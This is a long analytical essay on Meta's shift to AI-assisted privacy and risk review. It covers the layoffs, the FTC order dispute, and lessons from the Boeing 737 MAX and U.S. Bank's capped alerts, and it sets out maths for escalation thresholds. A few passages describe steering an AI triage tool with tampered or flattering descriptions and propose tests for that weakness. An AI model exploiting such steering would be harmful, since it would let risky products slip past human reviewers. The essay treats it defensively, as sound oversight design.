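In a memo on 23 October 2025, Protti told Meta's risk organisation that the company was cutting jobs there. He wrote that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so some areas needed fewer people. He did not give a number, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a New York Times report that the cuts affected more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Some of them were moving to other jobs, according to the newspaper's sources, as cited by CPO Magazine.

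Some coverage presented this as AI replacing compliance staff. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* was more cautious, noting that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. It added that the company had hired heavily in the early 2020s, cut staff in 2023 and then hired again, so it may simply have tidied up its processes and found it had too many people. AI probably played some part, given the "AI-driven decision" in the earlier documents, but the memo alone doesn't show how large that part was.

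The memo's claim about accuracy is more important than its claim about consistency, and Meta has published no figures to support it. The consistency claim is easier to believe because software that applies fixed rules will treat two identical questionnaires alike, which people often fail to do. However, the software will also repeat the same mistake whenever the same answers come up.

Protti wrote that the remaining staff could concentrate on "complex" and "high-impact" work. They have more time for each case only if the number of cases sent to people fell by a larger percentage than the number of reviewers, and Meta has released neither figure. If cases fell by 90% and staff by a third, for example, each case could get far more attention than before. But somebody also has to audit the automated decisions, which takes the same expertise, and this work grows as a company clears more cases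 automatically.

### Meta's account in 2026

Protti described the programme publicly in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. By then, Meta had expanded Privacy Review into "Risk Review", which also covers safety and security. This may partly explain why Protti counts "tens of thousands" of reviews a year, while Meta counted about 14,400 in 2023.

According to this account, AI fills in much of the paperwork in advance, finds the applicable legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on them. It usually does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most consequential cases. Protti writes that the AI does not replace human judgement. The stated goal is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

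| | Documents reported by Allyn and Bond | Protti |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | The product team answers a questionnaire | AI fills in key documents in advance |
| What the AI produces | An "instant decision" with requirements | A "first pass" and suggested safeguards |
| Who sends a case to a person | The product team | Not stated |
| What people do | Review some projects, mainly at the team's request | Double-check the AI and handle novel, high-impact cases |
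| Is manual review the default? | No | No, as a goal |
| Check on the AI's decisions | Audits | "Ongoing oversight" |

In both accounts, most projects should not get an old-style manual review. In the 2025 documents, the product team can usually go ahead after the AI has finished, whereas in Protti's version an expert seems to be involved in some way.

Protti's phrase "double checking" could describe either of two practices. Experts might look at every first pass by the AI before launch, which would give a person a chance to catch each mistake. Or they might look at only a sample, in which case the double-checking is an audit and most products launch without an expert checking the AI's work. Meta may also have changed the process between the two accounts.

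Human reviewers could feasibly check every case. A hundred reviewers working 220 days a year could look at 20,000 cases by taking about one a day each, and at 90,000 by taking about four. At four a day, they could check quickly whether the AI had missed something obvious, but could not review each case fully. A company would therefore not have to let nine in ten through unread just because of the number of reviews.

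Letting AI draft the paperwork could address part of Krieger's objection. A system that reads the code may detect that a feature collects location data even if a hurried product manager forgot to mention it. But a risk missing from the draft is likely to be missing from the rating too, especially if the same system produces both. Protti does not say whether Meta keeps the two steps separate.

### What outsiders cannot check

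Meta has not published the system's sensitivity, the results of its audits or the share of cases that reach a person. It also has not said how often product teams ask for a human review, or how often a reviewer then changes the outcome. Any of these would be more informative than the size of the budget.

Each side is asking readers to trust its account. Krieger had left the company three years before the redesign, most of the other critics spoke anonymously, and Protti runs the programme. The public evidence suggests that Meta now reviews products faster and with fewer people, but it does not show whether more harmful products are getting through.

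Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, who oppose automated assessment in general, note that Meta changed what its chatbots were allowed to do only after news outlets reported that the chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. This supports their argument that Meta's policies were flawed, a problem that better human or AI reviewers might not have fixed. It is poor evidence about the AI reviews, because it doesn't show that an automated review cleared the chatbots or that a human reviewer would have stopped them.

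The FTC may know more than the public, since the order entitles it to regular reports and gives the assessor grounds to demand evidence. But the assessments may be slow to cover the automated reviews. The first assessment covered the period up to April 2021, and the next period ended in spring 2023. If the two-year cycle has continued, another ended in spring 2025, just as Meta was introducing the new process. The first assessment to cover two full years of automated reviews would then arrive in mid-2027, and Meta would probably ask to keep much of it from the public.

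### Who controls the order

Besides banning launches until the assessor was satisfied, the FTC's 2023 proposal would have strengthened the order's provisions on Privacy Review and on assessing privacy risks across the company. More than three years later, Meta and the government are still arguing about whether the FTC has the power to make these changes.

The argument arises from how the parties structured the settlement. Facebook agreed that the FTC would reopen its own earlier case and enter a new administrative order there, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains. The parties put the privacy duties in that order rather than in a court injunction. The order's text was also attached to the judgment that the court approved, so the FTC and the court both have some claim to it.

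Meta argues that without a company's consent, the FTC can rewrite only orders it has won through litigation. It adds that nobody would pay $5 billion for a settlement the FTC could later change on its own. The FTC relies on a statute that lets it reopen its orders "at any time" if the facts or the law have changed enough or the public interest requires it.

Meta lost its early court challenges. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, ruled that the court had not kept jurisdiction over the agreement attached to it, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Mehrotra (2024) reported that in March 2024 an appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding while Meta pursued constitutional objections, finding that none was likely to succeed. In January 2025 (the date given in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of*, 2025),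 the agency ruled that it could modify consent orders, subject to the outcome in court.

In May 2025 the appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling. It held that a provision in the 2020 court order gave the lower court jurisdiction over Meta's challenge, according to MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). The decision allowed Meta to argue its challenge but did not decide who was right, and the company was still arguing it in November 2026, as Law360 reported.

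Whoever wins, Meta must keep reviewing every new or modified product, because both sides accept that the 2020 order is in force. If the FTC wins, it can return to its 2023 proposal. Meta might then have to convince the assessor that its triage system had no material weaknesses before it could launch anything, and the assessor probably couldn't confirm that without an estimate of how many risks the system misses. If Meta wins, the FTC would presumably have to ask the court for any change to the order. Neither result would settle whether automated reviews satisfy the present order, since the 2023 allegations are about reviews that people ran.

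In October 2026, a judge in a New Mexico state case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lies it had "systematically broadcast" about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The ruling concerned Meta's public statements, not its product reviews, but the FTC order also forbids Meta to misrepresent how well it protects people's information. Protti has publicly said that the AI-powered reviews deliver "dramatically better outcomes", and Meta will need audit results to support that claim if a regulator asks how it knows.

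## How new kinds of risk get classed as low-risk, and how to route them to people

Meta says its experts handle novel cases, but they can do so only if someone notices that a case is novel before the system clears it. This is difficult because a novel risk is one that the form, the rules and the system's past examples do not describe. Nothing in the case file points to it, so the system will tend to rate the case low-risk.

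### Seven ways to misroute a case

All but one of the examples here are invented, and they use the same photo-sharing app as before.

Suppose the app's team adds a tool that animates old photographs so the people in them seem to speak. The intake form has questions about account holders, but none about people who appear in photos and have no account. The team therefore answers every question truthfully without disclosing the main harm, which is that a user can make a former partner or a classmate appear to say anything.

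A true description can also mislead. One team writes that its feature "helps friends find a good time to chat" by showing when each person is usually online. Someone with no stake in the launch might write that it shows everyone on a woman's contact list, including a violent ex-husband, when she sleeps. The reviewer normally gets the first version, because the people who want to launch the feature fill in the form.

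Large changes often arrive in pieces. For example, a company might want to sell advertising based on the places people visit. In March it starts keeping location data for ninety days instead of one. In May its software starts labeling the stored places, for instance as a gym or a cancer clinic. In July the advertising system gets access to the labels. Anyone who saw the whole plan would have questions about the clinic, but each review form describes one modest change. The team may not be trying to avoid scrutiny, since engineers have good reasons to prefer small releases.

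Sometimes separate teams create a risk together without any overall plan. Suppose one team lets people search for accounts by school, and another starts showing the time and neighbourhood of each post. A stranger can now work out when a particular pupil walks home, although each feature seemed harmless to the team that built it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji report that Meta's AI app published people's chatbot queries on a public feed, including questions about rashes and court cases, and that many users did not realise this. This is a real example of familiar parts combining badly, though they do not describe how Meta reviewed the feed.

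The app then adds an AI companion that comments on users' photos. The company has already cleared hundreds of changes to the app's comments feature, and the form for this one uses much the same words. A system that rates cases by their resemblance to old ones will probably clear it. The important difference is that a lonely user may come to depend on the companion, but the form mentions this in one sentence at most.

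A correct rating can also go out of date. Reviewers cleared a download button for public photos years ago, when the worst likely result was an unwanted copy. Cheap software can now turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, but the button's code has not changed, so nobody submits a form for a new review.

The remaining problem arises when one AI both fills in the form and rates it. For example, it might read the design for a photo-export tool, miss that exported files keep their hidden location tags, and draft a form that doesn't mention location. It would then rate the tool low-risk based on that draft. A hurried product manager might have left the location question blank, and a reviewer could have asked about it, but the AI's draft looks complete, so the reviewer has less reason to ask.

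Companies can already buy tools that combine these jobs. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) describes software from the vendor DataGrail that picks out the most important risks and drafts a privacy assessment for a person to approve. A lawyer it quotes wants a person involved because the AI's conclusions may be "incorrect or incomplete". An incomplete list of risks is harder to catch than an incorrect statement, because the approver has to think of the missing risk themselves instead of checking a claim against the facts.

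Most of these problems would also mislead a human reviewer who had only the form. But a person can call the team or remember a related change from last month, while a system that reads one form at a time can't do either unless somebody builds that in.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Several of these mistakes occurred together in the safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. AI played no part in the review, but the case is useful because investigators later obtained internal emails and test results of a kind that outsiders rarely see.

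The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. The law lets it delegate much of this work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on its behalf. This delegation is a form of triage, in which the manufacturer's staff are meant to handle well-understood, low-risk designs so that the FAA can concentrate on safety-critical or novel ones. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to a report by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

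The MAX had new engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

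In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the MCAS software. The minutes record a concern that emphasising its newness might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, Speed Trim. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. Boeing replies that it never hid MCAS and repeatedly told regulators it was new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did so in some communications, and that the Speed Trim description was technically accurate. Even so, that description gave the FAA little reason to look closer.

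Boeing also had to rate how severe it would be if MCAS activated when it should not, on a scale from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". It chose "major" for normal flight, which meant that pilots might have less control or more work. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains that this rating assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could set MCAS off, so the test pilots never faced the other effects of such a fault, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

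Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". The company recorded this in internal documents but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. The "major" rating also meant that MCAS did not need a backup sensor.

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights seldom meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

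Boeing reassessed the hazard at this point by having its pilots try the new version in a simulator, and it kept the "major" rating, the NTSB reports. But nobody reopened the whole safety case.

One was paperwork. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of an international team of experts called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion. Descriptions of MCAS were also scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737.

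Knowledge within the FAA was scattered too. The agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now had a wider range, but Boeing had not pointed out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers, according to an inspector general's report covered by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing says it told the FAA about the expansion "on numerous occasions". On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

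The rules did not require anyone to assess the changes together. Because the MAX was a version of an approved aircraft, Boeing had to assess only what it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. The FAA had kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS itself, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, then certified the aircraft in March 2017.

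Some Boeing engineers had questioned the safety of MCAS before the crashes. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, another asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting that month decided against a redesign. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

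MCAS may have received less scrutiny on the 737 MAX partly because Boeing had already put a system of the same name on a military tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought these differences meant the 737's version should have been treated as new. The reviewers believed the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a document for working through an unusual design question, if they had fully understood the system. None of the 737 MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

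The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It recommended updating the rule on changed products to deal with new technology in old designs. That recommendation was still open in June 2026.

The MCAS case is only partly comparable to AI triage. Pilots, engineers and regulators all examined MCAS, so the case offers no evidence that AI would have done worse. Software that compared the documents might even have flagged that one listed 0.6 degrees and another 2.5. An aircraft is also a single design that people test for years, while a company like Meta reviews thousands of small changes whose harms depend on what users do with them. The case is still relevant to AI triage because a rating given to an early version stayed in place after the product had changed. It also shows that sending something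 to a person achieves little if that person sees only a fragment of it.

### What experiments show about AI and unfamiliar risks

AI might help with some of these problems, because a language model can suggest risks that the form leaves out. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, participants often used the model's suggestions to find risks they had overlooked. One explained that they could recognise risks such as surveillance when they saw them. Recognising a risk on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, which is a good reason to give product teams a list of suggestions. But these results come from people working with AI on product ideas they had in front of them.

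Zheng and colleagues tested models working alone. The best model overall found an average of 42% of the risks that agencies had listed across the 73 assessments. Another model found 47%, but it also made more suggestions that matched nothing on the agency's list. A triage designer might prefer that model because reviewers can dismiss spurious risks more easily than they can consider risks they are never shown.

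Security breaches and unauthorised access made up 34.8% of the risks in the benchmark, and the models found them fairly reliably. A model can therefore score reasonably well by naming common risks, but this doesn't help it identify new ones.

The test was also easier than real triage in one respect. The models read descriptions that agencies had written for publication, and the researchers kept only the 73 of 499 documents in which they could cleanly separate the description from the risk analysis. A product team's form is likely to be shorter and to describe the product more favorably.

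Engineers have also tried using language models for hazard analysis. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that a system must avoid and works back to the control actions that could cause them. It suits accidents like the 737 MAX crashes, in which software worked as designed but acted on bad data. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy, judged against real analyses by engineers and researchers. This suggests that the models can follow the method, but agreement with an existing analysis cannot show that a model would find a hazard the engineers had missed.

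*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool itself. The hazards it identifies include a tampered description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed before errors are resolved. These are possible failures, and the analysis does not measure how often they occur. In product reviews, a team could also steer the result without tampering, by writing a flattering description.

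Zheng and colleagues did not reword their descriptions, so their results don't show how much a flattering description would change a rating. They also leave consistency across new kinds of system to future work. They did vary the instructions, and asking a model to reason step by step had effects on its F1 score for risks ranging from a tiny loss to a gain of 0.077. For the smallest Qwen model, it raised the share of risks found from 17% to 26%. Since an instruction can make that much difference, the description of the case might too.

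A company can test how much wording affects its own triage system. It can have one person rewrite 100 past cases as an enthusiastic product manager would, and another rewrite the same cases as a sceptic would, without changing any facts. If the system clears the enthusiastic version but escalates the sceptical version in 12 cases, then for about one case in eight, whether a person sees the case depends on wording alone.

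The company can test how the system handles unfamiliar cases in a similar way. It removes every example of one kind of product, such as AI companions, from the system's rules and past cases, then submits those products as if they were new. The share that the system escalates gives some idea of how it will treat the next unfamiliar product. The estimate is probably too optimistic if the underlying model's training data included material about AI companions, as any recent model's will have.

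### Environmental law's exception to its low-risk categories

US agencies have long faced this problem with categorical exclusions, and their procedures partly address it. Before an agency uses an exclusion, it must check for "extraordinary circumstances", meaning facts that could make a normally harmless kind of action harmful in this case. For example, repairing a footpath might qualify for an exclusion, but an endangered bird nesting beside the path would require a closer look. If such a circumstance exists, the agency must either establish that the effects will not be significant or carry out a fuller study.

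The Interior Department's list of these circumstances has included highly uncertain effects, unknown risks, actions that set a precedent, and actions whose effects are individually small but significant in combination. Officials therefore have to consider novelty and accumulation even when a project belongs to a low-risk category. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in 2025, so the details now depend on each agency's procedures.

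An exception like this works only if people apply it. The exclusion that covered Deepwater Horizon's exploration plan was not supposed to apply in relatively untested deep water, or to new or unusual technology. The regulator used the exclusion anyway, although the well was under about 1,500 metres of water. Companies had by then drilled many deep wells in the Gulf without a major spill, which may be why the depth no longer seemed untested. A limit in metres would have been harder to disregard as deep drilling became familiar.

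### Rules for routing cases to people

A company can build the same kind of override into AI triage. Each rule below should be able to escalate a case by itself, and a "low" rating from the model should never cancel an escalation.

Mandatory triggers come first because they are the simplest. They should be facts that someone can check, such as "an adult can message a child they do not know", rather than descriptions like "sensitive feature". The Joint Authorities Technical Review says other aviation authorities choose which items to examine themselves based on how critical and novel the items are and on past experience. It also called for the FAA to be directly involved whenever a manufacturer used a flight control surface in a new way. For a product, the equivalent is using existing data for a new purpose. An answer of "don't know" should be a trigger too. Triggers work well for severe harms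 that the company already knows about, however favorably a team describes its project. They fail when the form contains a wrong answer or when nobody has thought of the harm. Triggers should also be hard to waive for convenience. If reviewers hand a triggered case back to the product team, as the FAA handed back its safety analyses, someone outside the team should have to approve this and record why.

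Another test looks for cases unlike past ones. A common technique turns each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures the distance to the most similar past cases, and escalates the most distant proposals. If the invented company escalated the most unusual 2% of its 20,000 cases, reviewers would get 400 more a year, or about two each working day. The comparison should use only cases that people have fully reviewed. Otherwise, once the system wrongly clears one AI companion, the next one will look familiar.

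Measuring the distance between descriptions can miss a strange product if the team describes it in ordinary words. A cruder test compares facts. The company lists, say, 60 attributes that a product can have, such as "uses location" or "generates speech", and escalates any case with a pair of attributes that no fully reviewed case has combined. A computer can check all 1,770 possible pairs instantly without AI. This would catch the first chatbot with a public feed if both features were on the list, but it would miss the animated photographs if the list had no attribute for people without accounts.

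The system should also compare the form with the software's code and with records of where data go. If the form lists "approximate location" but the code requests a precise one, a person should review the case. This comparison finds false or missing answers, including those in an AI's draft, as long as a separate system makes it. The company has to repeat the comparison shortly before launch, because little of the code exists when a team first proposes a feature. The comparison can still miss risks that depend on how people use a feature, such as a violent ex-husband checking when his former wife is online.

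When a change arrives in pieces, the system can group everything that affects the same data or the same users and rate the group as a whole. It should compare the group with the last version that a person fully reviewed. Suppose the company treats any increase of less than 25% in how long it keeps data as minor, and a team raises a thirty-day period by 20% in each of five releases. If each release is compared only with the one before, all five pass, and the period grows to almost seventy-five days. If each is compared with the last full review, the second release already exceeds the limit, because two increases of 20% make 44%. Grouping works less well for combinations that nobody expected, like school search and post times, because the two teams may share no data and no manager. Expanding the groups to include everything isn't a solution, because every small change would then need a review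 of the whole app.

Clearances should expire, so that somebody looks at them again after the world has changed. Expiry by date alone creates a lot of work. If the invented company's 18,000 yearly clearances each lasted two years, from the third year at least 18,000 would come up for renewal annually, on top of the new cases. The company would be tempted to renew them automatically, with the same system that cleared them. It makes more sense to let most clearances last a long time and end some early when an event calls them into question. When tools for making fake nudes appear, for instance, the company can search for every live feature that lets strangers copy photos and send those features to reviewers. Somebody has to watch for such events, and a harm that emerges gradually may never produce one.

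Finally, any employee should be able to escalate any case. This is the best chance of catching risks that never reach a form, because engineers often know about a weakness long before anyone else does. Boeing's engineers knew, but their questions went to colleagues on the same programme, who had reasons to keep to the schedule. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt "undue pressure", according to the House Transportation Committee. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that such staff be able to speak openly with the FAA's engineers without fear of punishment. In a product company, the escalation should go straight to a reviewer outside the team and hold up the launch until that reviewer replies in writing. Escalation still depends on an employee recognising the risk and being willing to annoy their colleagues.

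All this takes up reviewers' time. If the five automatic rules each escalated 2% of cases independently, together they would escalate about 9.6%, or roughly 1,900 of the company's 20,000 cases. Its reviewers can handle 2,000, so unless the company hires more, they would have almost no time left for cases that the model rates as high-risk.

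## Setting the threshold for human review

The hypothetical company sends 2,000 cases a year to people because its reviewers have time for 2,000. Its staffing budget sets that number, regardless of how risky the 2,001st case is. A company can instead compare the cost of each review with the harm it would prevent, or decide how many risky cases it will accept missing and escalate enough cases to stay within that limit. Both methods take more work, and either may lead the company to conclude that it needs more reviewers.

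### Letting the number of staff decide

A company that sets its threshold by reviewer capacity ranks cases by estimated risk and sends them to reviewers, riskiest first, until the reviewers run out of time. A target such as "automate 90%" has the same effect, because it fixes the share of cases people will see before anyone knows what the cases are. If the number of dangerous proposals doubles one year, reviewers still see 2,000 cases and the system clears more dangerous ones.

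Banks provide the best evidence of how setting the threshold for human review goes wrong. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires them to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. People cannot read every payment, so software checks transactions against rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when one is met, such as when an account receives an unusual amount of money. An investigator studies the alert and decides whether to file a report. Transactions that raise no alert are the bank's cleared cases.

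U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number it could handle. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from at least 2009 until 2014 the bank configured its software to produce a set number of alerts each month. It also capped alerts from the six of its 22 scenarios that produced the most. In 2012 it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts was "based solely on staffing levels" and called this "a risk item."

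The bank knew from its own tests that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. From 2007 its investigators fully reviewed samples of activity that had fallen just short of an alert, which banks call below-threshold testing. In November 2011 staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

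The samples came from just below the threshold, where suspicious transactions should be most common, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that the bank was missing half of all suspicious activity. A report also records only a suspicion, which may turn out to be unfounded. But a threshold is clearly too high if half the cases just below it deserve a report. An outside consultant got a similar result in about 2014, finding no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits.

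The bank later reviewed old transactions, mostly in six-month samples, and filed 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, on activity that its alert limits had caused it to miss. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million in a related criminal case. FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry it considered capping alerts to match staffing levels reckless.

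### Weighing a review against the harm it could prevent

Let *p* be the chance that a case would do serious harm, *c* the cost of a full review, *h* the chance that a reviewer catches the harm, and *L* the loss if nobody catches it. If the company clears the case, the expected loss is *pL*. If it escalates the case, it pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer overlooks the harm, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. Escalating is at least as cheap as clearing when

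*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* ≤ *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ *c*/(*hL*).

Suppose a review costs $2,000, including the reviewer's time and the launch delay, and reviewers catch 80% of serious harms. If a missed harm costs $1 million, the company should escalate any case with at least a 0.25% chance of serious harm. If a missed harm costs $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

These thresholds are much lower than most people would guess. Even at the smaller loss, a case with a 99.7% chance of being harmless is worth paying to review.

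The average risk in the company's 18,000 cleared cases is 0.22% at 80% sensitivity (40 misses) and 0.056% at 95% (10 misses). If a miss costs $10 million, both averages are above the 0.025% threshold, so a case picked at random from the cleared pile would be worth reviewing. If a miss costs $1 million, both are below the 0.25% threshold, and the company appears to be clearing the right cases.

It may not be, because an average doesn't tell us where the risk is concentrated. Here is one way the 80% system's scores might divide the cases:

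| Cases, in order of estimated risk | Seriously harmful | Average risk | Cost of reviewing them all | Harms that reviewers would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2,000 (escalated) | 160 | 8.0% | $4 million | 128 |
| Next 2,000 (cleared) | 30 | 1.5% | $4 million | 24 |
| Last 16,000 (cleared) | 10 | 0.06% | $32 million | 8 |

The two cleared groups together have an average risk of 0.22%, but the cases nearest the cutoff have six times the threshold risk. If each harm costs $1 million, reviewing those cases would cost $4 million and prevent $24 million of losses. Reviewing the other 16,000 would cost $32 million and prevent only $8 million. The company should therefore review twice as many cases as it does now, adding only those nearest the cutoff. The same model would then escalate 190 of the 200 harmful cases, a sensitivity of 95%.

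The same calculation can be used to work out how much a threshold implies that preventing a harm is worth. By stopping at 2,000 cases, the company declines to spend $4 million to prevent 24 serious harms, so it is acting as if preventing each one were worth less than about $167,000. Any threshold implies such a value, even one based on how many reviewers are available. At U.S. Bank, half the reviews just below the threshold produced a report, so each extra report would have required roughly two investigations. By keeping the caps, the bank treated a report as worth less than the cost of those investigations.

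A company should set *h* to the share of harms that competent reviewers catch when they have enough time. If it instead uses the rate for rushed reviewers, and they catch only 20%, the threshold at a $1 million loss rises from 0.25% to 1%. The arithmetic is correct, since a bad review prevents little harm, but the company could then use its bad reviews to justify reviewing fewer cases. It should treat any shortfall in its reviewers' catch rate as a problem to fix.

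### When other people bear the loss

The rule gives a sensible answer only if *L* includes everyone's losses. A company is tempted to count only its own, such as fines, refunds and bad publicity. Suppose a product does $10 million of harm to its users and costs the company $500,000. The company's private threshold would be 0.5%, twenty times the 0.025% threshold that counts the users' losses. Reviewing cases between the two thresholds would be worthwhile for society but would lose the company money.

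Money laundering is close to a pure case of this. The bank pays the investigators, while most of the harm falls on the victims of drug trafficking, fraud and other crimes whose proceeds pass through its accounts. Unless a regulator intervenes, investigations are an expense with almost no return for the bank.

The typical loss can also mislead when a few misses would be disastrous. If 99 misses in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion, the average miss costs about $11 million, and the threshold should be about 0.023%. A company that used the typical $1 million would set the threshold about eleven times as high as it should be. Its records may not include a billion-dollar miss, in which case the $1 million figure would look correct.

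People disagree about how to price some harms, such as a stranger finding a child. Adding up dollars also treats a thousand people who lose $1,000 each the same as one person who loses everything. The company can still calculate the price its threshold implies and ask whether its executives would defend that price to the people at risk. If they would not, the threshold is too high. For a few harms, the decision to send a case to human review should not depend on any estimate of *p*, so the company also needs mandatory triggers.

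The rule also doesn't determine what the law requires of a company. Meta can use it to help decide which reviews need a person's time, but must still complete every review that the FTC order requires.

### Checking the probabilities

All of this assumes that *p* is a real probability. A model may return "0.25%" because the prompt asked for a percentage, even if that number doesn't match how often harm occurs. A model is calibrated if its numbers do match, so that, for example, about 1% of the cases it rates at 1% turn out to be harmful.

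To check this, the company gathers past cases that people have fully reviewed and that the model was not trained on. It groups them by score and counts the harmful cases in each group. Suppose the model scored 4,000 cases at about 0.25%, which means about ten should be harmful. If reviewers found 40, the true risk in that group is about 1%, and the company should treat a score of 0.25% as 1%. Doing this for every group gives the company a table for converting scores into probabilities.

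Risk scores near a low threshold are the hardest to check because harm is so rare there. Of 400 cases with a true risk of 0.25%, we would expect one to be harmful, so finding none would prove very little. The company also needs full reviews of some cleared cases, because none of the cases it escalated scored below the threshold. It can decide how many to review as part of the cleared-case audit.

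To be useful, a model must not only be well calibrated but also rank harmful cases above harmless ones. In the running example, a model that rated every case at 1%, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but would give no basis for choosing which cases to escalate.

### Letting the model decline to decide

A model might rate both a new font and a new AI companion at 0.1% risk. Its training data includes thousands of fonts and no companions, so the second estimate deserves much less trust. Selective prediction uses this difference by letting the system decide only the cases on which it is confident and sending the rest to human reviewers.

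The system first needs a measure of confidence, such as how often the model gives the same answer when the question is worded in different ways. The company then tests different confidence thresholds on past cases with known answers. For each threshold, it calculates coverage, which is the share of cases the model would decide, and the error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. The company picks the threshold that gives the most coverage while keeping the error rate acceptable, with a margin in case the model made fewer errors on the sample than it would on other cases.

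*Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies this idea to language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The user sets a minimum level of agreement with humans, and the system accepts a model's verdict only when the model's confidence, estimated by simulating human annotators, is high enough. If a cheap model's confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over. In tests on part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, GPT-4 on its own almost never reached 80% agreement. The method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons, even though it used much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B.

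This is encouraging because it shows that a model's uncertainty can be informative enough to act on. But for risk triage, the company needs a limit on how often the system clears a harmful case. A guarantee of agreement doesn't provide that, because serious harms are so rare that a system could clear them all and still agree with a perfect reviewer almost every time. *Trust or Escalate* also sends doubtful cases to another model, which may miss the same harms as the first.

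### Putting a ceiling on misses

A company that can't put a price on harm can decide instead that the system may clear at most, say, 5% of seriously harmful cases. It then needs to find the threshold that achieves this. Conformal risk control is a way to do so with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect past cases that people found to be seriously harmful and that the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 199.
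2. Have the model score each one, and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so that nine of the 199 fall below it.
4. Escalate every new case that scores at or above the threshold.

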